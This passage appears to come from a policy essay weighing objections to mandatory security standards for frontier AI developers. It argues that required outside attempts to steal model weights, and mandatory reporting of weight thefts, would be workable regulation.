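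Opponents of mandatory security standards can point out that, if Anthropic is right about its rivals, no leading developer has reached the level it recommends. A law that required SL4 immediately would stop frontier development or, more likely, go unenforced, and Chinese developers would be free to continue. Security rules also go out of date quickly. OpenAI rewrote its isolation rules within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, when a regulator might still have been arranging a consultation. Fixed costs also favour richer companies, so Anthropic's enthusiasm for regulation deserves scrutiny, even though its policy asks governments to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

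Most of these objections apply to a law that prescribes particular equipment or immediately demands a level of security that developers can't reach. They are much weaker against a law that requires large developers to let skilled outsiders try to steal their model weights, then to show the results to a regulator and fix the weaknesses the outsiders exploited. Such a requirement would stay current because the testers would keep up with new technology. It would need enough qualified testers who don't depend on the developers for most of their income, and there may be too few at present.

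Requiring developers to report stolen weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt, would be even less of a burden. An honest developer would have to do almost nothing until a theft happened, and its report would give other companies a chance to fix the same weakness.
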